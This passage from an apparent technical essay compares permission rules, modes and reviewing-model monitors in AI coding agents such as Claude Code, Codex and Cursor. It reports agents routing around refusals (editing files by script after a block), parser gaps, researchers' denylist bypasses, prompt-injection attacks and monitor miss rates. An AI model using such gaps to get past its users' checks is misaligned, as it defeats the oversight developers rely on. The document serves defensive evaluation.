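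These figures rest on a guess about what each list was meant to block. If a list denied one command for printing a file, Chen and Lin assumed it was meant to stop the agent from printing the file by any means. A list meant only to block one troublesome program would count as having failed. The study also left out network operations, so it has no figure for pushes. Its search can't have found every command that works, so by its own definition of a gap, the true rates can only be higher.

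Adding the missing commands would be a lot of work. On the test system, lists that blocked some ways of reading a file needed an average of 217 more commands to block them all, and lists that blocked some ways of writing one needed 97. Changing a file's permissions took only three. Many of the missing programs also have ordinary uses. Programs that could produce several of the seven effects got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could produce only one. Chen and Lin conclude that list authors omit versatile programs deliberately, to keep them available for other work. That is plausible, but a program with more functions also has more chances to get past a list, whatever the list's author intended.

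Even a complete list would depend on the harness parsing each command correctly. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, points out that a harness checks a command using its own parse, then passes the text to a shell that may parse it differently. Li tested eight agents, not including Claude Code, with two models each. All 16 combinations produced effects that the policy prohibited, 14 of them under configured restrictions.

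Anthropic cautions that a deny rule for a shell command isn't a security boundary, but says the rule does cover "the invocation Claude usually produces". That coverage is the main argument for writing such rules. Chen and Lin assume an adversary who knows the list and can dictate the agent's commands. The developer is mostly worried about an agent that finishes its work and pushes out of habit, and a habitual push normally takes the usual form. How useful the rule is to her depends on the share of attempted pushes it matches. It would have to match all of them to be a guarantee, but it can be a useful precaution without doing so.

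Anthropic gives no figure for "usually", and any figure would best describe an agent's first attempt. The rule may match a smaller share of attempts after a refusal, because the model can respond by trying a different form. When Claude Code refused its edits, Bell Main's agent changed the same files with a script.

An agent can bypass a check by accident, without first being refused. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, Markus Eisele describes a hook he wrote for IBM's Bob Shell to keep edits inside two source folders. He attached it to the tool `write_file`, but the agent made its edits with `apply_diff`, so the hook never ran. The agent had stayed within the permitted folders, so it had no reason to avoid the hook.

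Claude Code avoids this gap because an `Edit` rule applies to all its built-in editing tools. Claude Code also applies file rules to shell commands that it recognises as reading or writing files, and to files that receive a command's output. Anthropic's changelog (2026) records further extensions. On 9 November, for example, the checks for two common file commands began to cover another way of writing them. Such changes bring the rules closer to the effects users care about, which is a good reason to keep the harness up to date. But Anthropic still has to add each form by hand, and it says that file rules don't reach a script that opens files itself. A sandbox can stop such a script, however the command is written.

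### Blocking too much

The developer might try to close the gaps with a broader pattern, such as `Bash(*push*)`. This would catch more pushes, but it would also block `git commit -m "Fix push notifications"` and any search of the code for the word "push", because the pattern matches the word anywhere in the command. It would still miss a script that pushes if the command that starts the script doesn't contain "push".

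A narrow deny rule can also trigger unnecessary permission prompts when the harness can't determine which files a command will touch. Aident AI's company blog post *Claude Code Keeps Prompting for Read(.env)?* describes this problem in version 2.1.259. If users had denied reads of `.env` files, Claude Code asked for permission when the agent ran certain recursive searches, or commands that followed a change of directory, even if they were harmless. The post advises users to keep the rule and search a named folder instead.

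*Ajar* (2026), a benchmark of defences for AI agents, calls such errors over-restriction, which it defines as refusing calls that a task entitles the agent to make. It reports over-restriction alongside the excess calls that a defence lets through, because any defence can look safe if it refuses enough calls. Four defences ran under the same two deciding models. Under one of these models, Sonnet-5, the defence that refused the most legitimate calls also let through the second-fewest excess calls, so part of its apparent safety came from blocking useful work. But the defence that let through the fewest excess calls also refused the fewest legitimate ones, so a defence can stop more excess calls without blocking more useful work.

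Li built a stricter checker that accepts only a limited part of the shell's language and runs exactly the command it has approved. In a test with ten models, none of 90 attacks succeeded with the checker, compared with 62 of 90 without it. The agents also finished fewer harmless tasks, 74 of 100 compared with 93 without it. With the checker, the six most capable models finished 56 of their 60 tasks and the four smaller ones finished 18 of 40. The stronger models seem to have handled the restricted syntax better, though some of the smaller models' failures may have had nothing to do with the checker.

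*Permission Denied* (2026) examined agents in environments with strict limits on network access, privileges and files. These limits differ from deny rules but also block operations. Under the strictest policy described, 675 of 2,051 trials had at least one blocked action. On tasks that the policy affected, failed trials had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful ones. The paper treats this as an association, not a cause. An agent that is already failing may try more things and run into more limits.

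Rules that name an effect in plain language and leave a model to judge which actions have it also block too much. Beno, who built such a product, found in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) that eight leading models interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions when each rule was a one-sentence definition.

Users are more likely to notice a rule that blocks too much than one that blocks too little. A refusal appears in the session and may stop the work, while a call the rule misses runs like any other. In everyday use, people therefore see more reasons to loosen their rules than to tighten them. Bell Main discovered that her code repository was unprotected only because the same rule was blocking her work in the other one.

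## Deny rules when approval prompts are off

Bell Main's rule stopped protecting her files when the session moved to another directory. A deny rule could also stop working when the session moves to another permission mode. The third condition for a hard prohibition is therefore that the rule applies in every mode.

Users often change modes mid-session. In Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it on 24 November 2026, Shift+Tab cycles through the modes, and a user cycling toward auto mode may pass through `bypassPermissions`. The permission prompt for a shell command can include an option that approves the command and switches to auto mode. If the user enabled `bypassPermissions` at launch, the prompt for approving a plan offers to switch to that mode for the rest of the session. If a ban depended on the mode, any of these mode changes could lift it.

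### Claude Code's six modes

The table shows what Claude Code does with a call in each mode, according to Anthropic's documentation of 24 and 25 November 2026. It applies when the sandbox is off and no installed mod approves calls.

| Mode | A deny rule matches | An ask rule matches | Only an allow rule matches | No rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Refuses | Asks | Runs | Runs reads, asks about most other calls |
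| `acceptEdits` | Refuses | Asks | Runs | Runs reads, plus file edits and common file commands in the working directory; asks about most other calls |
| `plan` | Refuses | Asks | Can run a shell command, but not a file edit | Runs reads; the reviewing model or a person decides on commands; blocks edits until the user approves a plan |
| `auto` | Refuses | Asks | Runs, except that Claude Code suspends very broad rules such as `Bash(*)` | Runs reads and edits in the working directory; the reviewing model decides most other calls |
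| `dontAsk` | Refuses | Refuses | Runs | Runs reads, refuses calls that would need approval |
| `bypassPermissions` | Refuses | Asks | Runs, as it would without the rule | Runs |

In all six modes, Claude Code refuses a call that matches a deny rule, so it meets the third condition, apart from the exception for mods. The entries for plan mode also have an exception, which applies if the user started an interactive terminal session with `bypassPermissions` available. In that case, Claude Code tells the model not to edit during planning but doesn't block edits. An edit or command that the model attempts anyway runs without a prompt, unless a deny or ask rule matches it.

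The effect of a gap in a deny rule depends on the mode, because the modes differ most in how they treat a call that no rule matches. Suppose the agent writes a push in a form that the deny rule `Bash(git push *)` doesn't match, and no other rule matches it either. Claude Code asks a person in Manual mode, refuses the push in `dontAsk` mode and runs it in `bypassPermissions` mode. In auto mode the reviewing model decides, and by default it permits pushes to most branches.

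The stricter modes wouldn't give the developer this protection, because her allow rule for `git *` matches and approves the unusual push. She could replace that rule with `Bash(git add *)` and `Bash(git commit *)`, allow the test command, and run the agent in `dontAsk` mode. Claude Code would then refuse the unusual push even though her deny rule doesn't match it, but a push inside the test script would still run.

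In auto mode with Code Mode on, the model writes code that makes tool calls, and the reviewing model checks the code once before it runs. Deny rules still apply to those calls, but Anthropic warns that the agent can run shell commands in forms the rules don't match.

### Why allow rules have no effect in bypassPermissions

Claude Code checks deny and ask rules first, then the permission mode, then allow rules. It therefore refuses any call that matches a deny rule, even in `bypassPermissions` mode. In that mode, it approves almost every remaining call before checking the allow rules, so those rules have no effect.

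The calls that run without asking are (A ∪ M) \ (D ∪ Q). When approval prompts are off, M, the set of calls the mode approves, contains nearly every call. Adding A makes no difference, so the formula simplifies to M \ (D ∪ Q).

An allow list therefore doesn't restrict an agent in this mode. In Anthropic's example, a program allows only the Read tool and sets `bypassPermissions`, and Claude Code still approves calls to the shell and the editing tools. A programmer who wants a read-only agent can use `dontAsk` mode instead, which refuses calls that need approval but don't have it. Even in that mode, the agent doesn't need an allow rule to run read-only shell commands or start helper agents.

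Programs built on the Agent SDK can lose their own checks in the same way. A programmer can supply a `canUseTool` function, which approves or denies tool calls that no earlier step has resolved. In `bypassPermissions` mode few calls reach this function, so checks placed there rarely run. The TypeScript SDK prints a warning about this combination. Anthropic recommends putting such checks in a PreToolUse hook instead.

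The lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask for approval. Turning off approval prompts changes only when the agent must ask. A deny rule limits what the agent can touch, at least through the calls the rule matches, and doesn't rely on a prompt, so it still applies when prompts are off.

Some of Claude Code's other protections do lapse in `bypassPermissions` mode. Claude Code normally prompts before the agent writes to protected paths, such as the `.git` directory, or has the reviewing model check the write, but in this mode it allows the write. A user who wants to keep the agent's file tools out of such a directory in every mode needs a deny rule. For files outside the project, the user doesn't have to list any paths, because the settings `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` and `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories` make the file tools refuse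 reads or writes there in every mode.

### Ask rules with nobody to answer

An ask rule also applies in `bypassPermissions` mode, but its effect in an unattended run depends on how the user started the agent. In an interactive terminal session, Claude Code waits for the user to answer the prompt. In a scripted run in this mode, Claude Code denies the few calls that would still prompt, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* as of 23 September 2026.

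In a program built on the SDK, the call goes to the `canUseTool` function, which may decide without asking a person. If the programmer wrote it to approve everything, it approves the push as well. A user can also install a hook that answers permission prompts. With a deny rule, Claude Code refuses the call before it consults `canUseTool` or shows a prompt, so neither the function nor the hook can approve it.

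Turning on the sandbox can also remove the prompt. With the default settings, Anthropic treats the sandbox's limits as a substitute for an ask rule covering the whole shell, so if the developer puts `Bash` in her ask list, sandboxed commands still run without a prompt outside plan mode. An ask rule for particular commands, such as `Bash(git push *)`, still triggers a prompt.

### Deletions of critical directories

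A built-in check makes Claude Code ask for approval before it runs `rm` or `rmdir` on a path it recognises as critical. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses to run the command. Critical paths include the root of the file system, the directories directly below it, the user's home directory, and the working directory and its parents. The check also covers commands in which an empty variable could turn a small deletion into one that starts at the root. No allow rule or PreToolUse hook can approve these deletions.

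In Manual and `acceptEdits` modes, Claude Code asks a person, and in `dontAsk` mode it refuses. In auto and `bypassPermissions` modes, since version 2.1.281, a terminal session handles the deletion as follows:

1. Claude Code shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If the user presses any key, the countdown stops and the prompt waits for an answer.
2. If the countdown runs out, Claude Code denies the command and tells the model what to do instead, so the session can continue.
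3. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message.

These prompts therefore delay an agent working alone overnight by at most six minutes. In September, Claude Code in auto mode still sent such deletions to the reviewing model. By 24 November it had stopped doing this by default, and an SDK session in auto mode now refuses the deletions without calling `canUseTool`.

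An ask rule can leave the agent waiting with no countdown. If the developer puts `Bash(rm *)` in her ask list, Claude Code asks before the deletion and sets no time limit, even in auto mode. She might add the rule as a precaution and find the agent still waiting at the prompt in the morning. Putting `Bash(rm *)` in the deny list instead would block the deletion at once, but it would also block every harmless use of `rm`.

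Users can change the check with environment variables set before starting Claude Code. `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_DANGEROUS_RM_TIMEOUT` removes the time limit in `bypassPermissions` mode, and in auto mode it returns the decision to the reviewing model. From version 2.1.311, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` removes the prompt itself in `bypassPermissions` mode, so a command to delete the home directory can run without approval. Anthropic tells users to set this variable only in an isolated environment whose contents they are willing to lose.

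This second variable has no effect if any deny or ask rule targets the Bash, Edit or Read tool, and removing the rule later in the session doesn't change this. So the developer's rule against pushing would also keep the deletion prompt on. Claude Code also ignores the variable in settings files, so a downloaded project can't turn the prompt off through its settings.

Like a deny rule for a shell command, the check can miss some deletions, and it doesn't cover other programs that delete files. In `bypassPermissions` mode, a deletion it misses runs without a prompt. The check can also interrupt harmless work, because Claude Code shows the same kind of prompt for some commands it can't fully parse, even if they don't delete anything.

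Windows users who turn on the PowerShell tool get a stricter check. If PowerShell's deletion command, `Remove-Item`, targets a system path or the home directory, Claude Code refuses to run it in every mode, without asking the user.

### Deny rules in other products

Docker's *Permissions* (26 November 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Docker Agent, which runs agents that their authors define in configuration files. Docker Agent labels each call safe, destructive or unknown, and the session's safety mode decides calls that no rule matches:

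- `strict` asks about every call.
- `balanced` runs safe calls and asks about the rest.
- `restricted`, meant for unattended runs, runs safe calls and refuses the rest.
- `autonomous`, which replaces the older `--yolo`, runs everything.

Deny rules apply in all four modes, so Docker Agent meets the third condition. Its ask rules are weaker than Claude Code's. Docker Agent checks allow rules before ask rules, so if the developer allowed all git commands and put pushes in the ask list, pushes would run without a prompt. The `balanced`, `restricted` and `autonomous` modes also override ask rules in a configuration file. Only an ask rule that the user sets for the session prompts in every mode. A user who moves from Claude Code to Docker Agent with the same ask rule for `git push` could lose the prompt without noticing.

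Copilot CLI's deny rules also apply when approval prompts are off. In Gemini CLI, the user has to check a deny rule's modes and priority, because either can stop the rule from applying in `yolo` mode.

In Codex CLI, a deny rule has the decision `forbidden`. OpenAI stated in May 2026 that Codex applies the most restrictive decision when several rules match. It is unconfirmed whether a `forbidden` rule still blocks a command under `--yolo`, so users should test this before relying on it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses rules to block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them. In that setup, the rules supplement the sandbox, which `--yolo` removes.

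Codex also has a setting, which OpenAI documented in March 2026, that automatically rejects the kinds of prompt a user chooses and leaves the others interactive. Users can include the prompts that rules produce, so that an ask rule leads to a rejection when nobody is there to answer.

JetBrains' *Add commands to Action Allowlist* (30 November 2026) describes a rule file for Junie, the company's coding agent, with only two actions, `allow` and `ask`. The strictest rule the developer could write there for `git push` is therefore an ask rule. Junie CLI asks for approval only when brave mode, its autonomous setting, is off, so the rule would apparently give no protection in brave mode.

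| Product | Form of the deny rule | Does it hold in the autonomous mode? | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Entry in the deny list | Yes, unless an installed mod approves the call | 25 November 2026 |
| Docker Agent | Entry in the deny list | Yes | 26 November 2026 |
| Copilot CLI | `--deny-tool` | Yes | 26 August 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Rule with the decision `deny` | Depends on the rule's priority and modes | 14 August 2026 |
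| Codex CLI | Rule with the decision `forbidden` | Unconfirmed for `--yolo` | May 2026 |
| Junie CLI | None in the allowlist file | There is no such rule to apply | 30 November 2026 |

It is unconfirmed whether the agent built into VS Code lets users write deny rules. In Roo Code, a VS Code extension, the defective deny list applied only when automatic execution was on.

### Switches that forbid autonomous modes

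Deny rules cover only the calls that someone thought to list, so an organisation may prefer to forbid autonomous modes. In Claude Code, an administrator can set `disableBypassPermissionsMode` or `disableAutoMode` to `"disable"` in managed settings. The keys work in any settings file, so developers can also disable a mode for themselves. Since version 2.1.251, a session already in auto mode leaves it when it receives an administrator's ban.

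Forbidding `bypassPermissions` doesn't bring back every prompt. An employee could still add `Bash` to her allow list and run most shell commands without prompts in Manual mode. To prevent this, the organisation would also have to set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes managed settings the only source of permission rules. A hook that approves calls has much the same effect as a broad allow rule, so the organisation should check employees' hooks too.

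Anthropic also limits how a session can enter `bypassPermissions` mode. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if it names this as the starting mode, and a user can't switch to it in a session that started without it enabled. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code refuses to start in this mode with administrator privileges outside a recognised sandbox. Docker, by contrast, lets the author of an agent's configuration file make `autonomous` the default for anyone who hasn't chosen a mode. It therefore advises users to review other people's files before running them, or to set their own default.

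Administrators can also add their own bans. In Codex, they can enforce restrictive rules through a file called `requirements.toml`. In Claude Code, users can't override managed deny rules but can widen read access under the sandbox's file rules, according to University of Vermont guidance updated on 31 August 2026.

### Cursor's denylist

Cursor once had a deny list for its autonomous mode, then called auto-run or yolo mode. Users listed commands that needed explicit permission, and the agent ran other commands on its own. The list was one of the few remaining checks on terminal commands in this mode.

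Some users reported that the list didn't work. In an undated thread on Cursor's forum, datproto wrote that the agent still installed packages with `pnpm add`, even though that command was on the list. Another user had the same problem with a command that starts a development server. A third suggested deleting the auto-run prompt, an optional setting, because that had worked for them. The reply was that no such prompt was set. Nobody in the thread identified the cause.

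Information Security Buzz reported on 22 July 2025 that researchers at the security company Backslash had found four ways for a compromised agent to run commands despite Cursor's denylist. According to the researchers, Cursor first replied that users could have prevented this by writing more complete lists. Cursor then acknowledged the problems and confirmed that it would deprecate the denylist in version 1.3.

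The forum reports are less rigorous than the security research, but they may weaken the case for the list more. The forum users described ordinary commands in their ordinary form, which such a list ought to stop. Backslash considered an agent that was trying to get around the ban, and few people would expect a list of commands to stop that.

Some users nevertheless wanted a deny list. *Command Line*, an undated forum post, complains that the allow list recognises only a program's name, so allowing a database tool also allows its option for resetting the database. The post asks for explicit denies with instructions on what to do instead. *Huge fan of "allowlist" terminal (NOT sandbox!)*, also undated, asks for a deny list alongside the allow list, to forbid `git push` in any form, and says that the agent often ignores written instructions about such commands. It also asks that Cursor refuse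 the whole command line before it reaches the terminal, with a response that lets the model rewrite the command, try another approach or ask the user.

As of 24 November 2026, Cursor's closest substitute appears to be its list of `block_instructions`. The reviewing model can overrule these instructions, so even in Auto-review they aren't the fixed ban that the second author asks for in the post. "Run Everything" mode doesn't use the reviewing model, so the instructions have no effect there and fail the third condition.

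### Should an autonomous mode have a deny list?

The main argument for a deny list is that many people will turn off approval prompts anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that some developers do this and that the results can be destructive. A deny list gives these developers some protection without interrupting them.

Backslash's researchers argued the opposite about Cursor, saying that its design gave users "a false sense of security" because Cursor encouraged them to rely on the list and then blamed them when it failed. Backslash has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a security extension for such agents. But *Command Line* provides some support for it. Its author says that with explicit denies "we can trust YOLO mode to run autonomously", which is more trust than any deny list for a general-purpose shell justifies.

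Both arguments can be right. In any given mode, a new deny rule can't add to the calls that run without asking. But if the rule reassures the developer enough that she switches from Manual mode to `bypassPermissions`, nearly every call will run without asking, instead of a small set of harmless ones. The switch then lets far more calls run without asking than her rule blocks.

Whether a deny list is a net gain depends on how many users would have turned off the prompts without one. *Command Line*, one of the forum posts, requests a deny list so that the user can run yolo mode. The other post requests one as an addition to an allow list, from a user with no interest in yolo mode, for whom the list would be pure gain.

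Removing a deny list can make users safer or less safe, depending on what they switch to. A Cursor user who switched to an allow list probably became safer, because Cursor would then ask before running any command not on the list. A user who switched to running everything lost the partial protection the deny list had provided. Information Security Buzz recommended the allow list, but many people had turned on auto-run to avoid frequent prompts.

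Anthropic and Docker keep their deny rules and warn users about the limits. Docker says its permissions help prevent accidents but shouldn't serve as a security boundary for untrusted agents. Keeping the rules with a warning seems better than removing them, though the warning would help more next to the switch that turns off the prompts, where users decide how much to trust the rules.

Anthropic also tells users to run `bypassPermissions` only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet access. A deny rule can still be useful there if the user has to relax the isolation. If the developer gives her container network access and git credentials so that the agent can download code, the container protects the rest of her laptop but doesn't stop a push to the shared server. Her deny rule would stop that push if the agent used the usual form of the command.

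## Refusals by a reviewing model

A deny rule blocks a push only when the command matches the pattern the developer wrote. In auto mode, Claude Code also has a reviewing model that judges many calls one at a time and can block a push that no pattern matches. Unlike a deny rule, which always gives the same result for the same call, the reviewing model may decide differently depending on the conversation and the instructions that come with that release, and it can make mistakes.

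The reviewing model can add refusals but can't override a deny rule, because Claude Code checks the rules first. The *Auto Mode* documentation for version 0.17.0 of Alibaba's Qwen Code describes the same order.

### How auto mode decides

As Anthropic documented it on 24 November 2026, Claude Code handles a call in auto mode in four steps:

1. It applies the deny, ask and allow rules. A match normally settles the matter.
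2. It approves reads, and edits to files in the working directory, apart from protected paths such as `.git`.
3. It sends most other calls to the reviewing model. These include shell commands that do more than read, web requests and the launch of helper agents.
4. If the reviewing model approves, the call runs. If it blocks the call, the agent receives a reason and carries on working.

An allow rule can therefore stop a call from reaching the reviewing model. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, but the documented list doesn't include rules like the developer's `Bash(git *)`. If she deleted her deny rule and relied on the reviewing model to stop pushes, her allow rule would approve `git push` at the first step. To prevent this, she can write narrower allow rules or set `autoMode.classifyAllShell` to `true`. According to Anthropic (22 October 2026), that setting suspends every allow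 rule for shell commands while auto mode is on.

The reviewing model applies rules written in ordinary English, which users and administrators can extend. A `hard_deny` entry blocks an action whatever the user says. A `soft_deny` entry blocks it unless an `allow` entry makes an exception or the user has asked for that exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which can overwrite history on the server, but "force-push this branch" does.

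A model interprets these entries, like Cursor's `block_instructions`, so they are not deny rules. A developer's `allow` entry can override her organisation's `soft_deny` entry.

### What the reviewing model receives

When Claude Code itself sends the review request, it includes the user's messages, the contents of CLAUDE.md and the agent's tool calls, except lookups such as file searches. It leaves out the agent's prose and the results of tool calls.

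Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains why the reviewing model sees neither the agent's justifications nor tool results. An agent could write a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action, and tool results can contain hostile instructions from a file or web page. But without tool results, the reviewing model can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the agent might have found the number in a search or made it up.

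In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the reviewing model worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When given only the tool calls, the model missed the fewest of these actions but blocked others that the user had plainly asked for.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, an undated documentation page, the reviewer in Codex receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and can run its own read-only checks. This gives it more evidence than Claude Code's reviewing model has, but also exposes it to more hostile text. Claude Code gives its reviewing model a few facts separately. For example, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and reports whether there is any.

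In most sessions, the only reason the agent receives for a block is the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". In March, Anthropic described an accompanying instruction to look for a safer path and not try to bypass the block.

### When no verdict arrives

The review itself can fail. Anthropic's error reference describes several causes, and in none of them does Claude Code run the call unreviewed.

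| Cause | The call | The rest of the run |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewing model is overloaded or times out | Blocked | The agent usually tries again |
| A separate safety filter rejects the review request because of earlier text in the conversation | Blocked | Claude Code tells the agent to continue with other tasks and not to retry |
| The conversation is too long to review, and Claude Code can't shorten it | A person decides in an interactive session; blocked in a scripted run | Continues |
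| A server was due to do the review but returns no verdict | Blocked | The turn stops after ten such responses in a row |

When the safety filter causes the denial, Claude Code tells the agent that the action has not been judged unsafe. Before version 2.1.225, it sent the same message whether the review had failed or the reviewing model had blocked the action, so the agent couldn't tell which had happened.

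The limit of ten has applied since version 2.1.280. A scripted run that reaches it ends with an error, so a fault in the review service could leave the developer with an unfinished task in the morning.

### "Don't push", overnight

Suppose the developer has no deny rule. She allows only the test command, `git add` and `git commit`, and starts the agent in auto mode with the message "Fix the failing test and commit the fix, but don't push."

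Around eleven, the agent commits a fix and proposes `git push`. No rule matches, so Claude Code sends the call and her message to the reviewing model, which blocks the push.

By three in the morning, the agent has moved on to related failures, and the conversation is long enough that Claude Code condenses it into a summary. The summary happens to omit the user's instruction not to push. When the agent proposes `git push` again, the reviewing model no longer receives that instruction. By default it permits an ordinary push unless the contents are dangerous, so it approves the call, and the commits reach the shared server.

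Claude Code would have refused both calls if her settings had included a deny rule for `git push *`. It reads deny rules from the settings, so condensing the conversation does not affect them.

She could also put the ban in CLAUDE.md or in a `hard_deny` entry. Either way, the ban is stored in a file, so it doesn't depend on a message staying in the conversation, but a model still has to apply it.

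| Ban on pushing | What applies it | After the conversation is condensed | A push in an unusual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't push" in a message | Reviewing model | May be lost | May be blocked |
| A line in CLAUDE.md | Reviewing model | Remains in the file | May be blocked |
| A `hard_deny` entry | Reviewing model | Remains in the settings | May be blocked |
| The deny rule `Bash(git push *)` | Claude Code | Remains in the settings | Not matched |

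The first three bans also depend on the mode, because no reviewing model checks the agent's calls in `bypassPermissions`. The deny rule and a written ban work well together because the rule reliably stops the usual push and the reviewing model may catch other pushes.

A ban that a user states in conversation can be stricter than she expects while it remains in the transcript. If she writes "don't push until the tests pass", the agent might see the tests pass and conclude that it can push. Anthropic says that only a later message from the user lifts a ban, not the agent's own judgment. In an overnight run, the ban would therefore stay in force after the tests pass, until she tells the agent it can push.

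Relying on the default rules is riskier, because they change. The list Anthropic shipped in March blocked direct pushes to a repository's default branch, but by 22 October the defaults allowed them. A developer who had relied on that block would have lost it without changing her configuration.

### How often reviewing models are wrong

The March engineering post gives error rates for a two-stage reviewing model that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first stage, the model made a quick yes-or-no decision, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flagged the call, it reasoned at length and decided again.

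| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous calls let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous calls through. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or a later check had flagged it. A 17% miss rate means about nine of the 52 were missed, and because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, so the model may do worse on new cases.

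In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push. It could make the same mistake when a developer's agent pushes out of habit, because the push is also loosely related to the task.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) gives newer figures. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and both allowed 110.

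The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. The figure for human review also depends on what the prompt shows. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants using a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, so they stopped 45%. With the most informative display, they approved only 29 of 120, though they also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Auto mode probably beats a tired person clicking through prompts, but the gap could be much smaller for someone who has good information and reads it.

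Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewing model, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a subset that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to examples Anthropic had studied.

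Trębacz and colleagues report similar results for Codex's reviewer, which in April ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its task. It missed 0.7% of injected attacks in three categories, but 9.8% across all categories, including destructive deletions. They say many of the additional missed actions weren't serious enough to block. The test sets are too different to rank the two products, but none of these results would satisfy someone who wanted a hard prohibition.

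### Limits on repeated refusals

After the reviewing model blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode stops deciding on its own. Users can't change either limit. The total carries on through the session and resets only when it reaches 20.

Anthropic's March post calls the limits a backstop against an agent that repeatedly pushes toward an outcome the user wouldn't want. If the reviewing model misses 17% of dangerous calls and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three dangerous attempts gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. With 20 attempts, the probability is about 98%. In practice the errors aren't independent, because the attempts resemble each other and the reviewing model receives much of the same transcript each time. Still, a harness needs the limits because a small chance of error per call can become a large one if the agent keeps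 trying.

Three blocks in a row also probably have a common cause. If the reviewing model blocked 0.4% of harmless calls at random, it would block three consecutive harmless calls less than once in ten million times. The agent may be repeatedly trying something forbidden, or the reviewing model may lack context, such as the fact that a particular server belongs to the company. A person can often quickly tell which it is. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that context is missing.

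In an interactive session, auto mode pauses at the limit and Claude Code prompts the user to approve the action. The agent waits for her response, and auto mode resumes if she approves.

A scripted run has no one to ask, unless the user has set up a tool to answer prompts. In March, Claude Code ended the process at this point. As of 24 November, it blocks the action and lets the agent continue. The change prevents a few mistaken blocks from ending an overnight run, but it also removes a safeguard from runs that nobody is watching. Codex is stricter and aborts the turn after 3 consecutive denials, or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

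Anthropic defines Claude Code's limits in terms of the reviewing model's blocks, so refusals by deny rules don't appear to count toward them. An agent running overnight could therefore keep retrying a forbidden `git push` without triggering a pause. This would waste time, but the rule would still block every attempt.

### When the agent's own model reviews

Deep Agents Code, a coding agent from LangChain, can use the same model to do the work and to review it. According to LangChain's documentation on 27 November 2026, its Auto mode immediately runs routine actions such as `git status` or an edit to an ordinary source file. A model checks whether other actions, such as `git commit`, fit what the user asked for. If the user hasn't chosen a reviewer, Deep Agents Code uses its default faster model from the same provider, or the agent's main model if it has no default for that provider.

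If the main model has wrongly concluded that the developer wants her work on the server, it may repeat that mistake when it reviews the push. Trębacz and colleagues give another reason for separating the roles in Codex. The agent has to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

LangChain warns that Auto is a heuristic and "not sandbox containment, an operating-system boundary, or a guarantee" that the model's actions are safe. Auto reviews the main agent's actions but not those of helper agents. Claude Code checks a helper agent's task before the agent starts, each action as it works, and its report at the end. LangChain limits Auto to interactive sessions, so the developer couldn't use it for a scripted overnight run. For such runs, Deep Agents Code relies on a list of permitted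 shell commands.

### Willison's objection

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected to this kind of protection on 24 March, the day Anthropic launched it. His main concern is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads. He was unconvinced by defences that rely on AI, because they are "non-deterministic by nature", and preferred a sandbox that deterministically restricts file access and network connections. He also noted that the default rules let an agent install the packages a project declares, even though an attacker might have compromised one of them.

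Anthropic's August post reports a test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models also resisted nearly all attacks in `bypassPermissions` mode, where the attack success rate averaged 0.09%. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that those models resist injection than that the reviewing model stops it.

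The next day, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it had missed and asked for independent confirmation. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 27 August 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims that it works 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code. If the 80% figure holds up, an average miss rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do, because the attacker can search for the cases the model gets wrong and reuse them.

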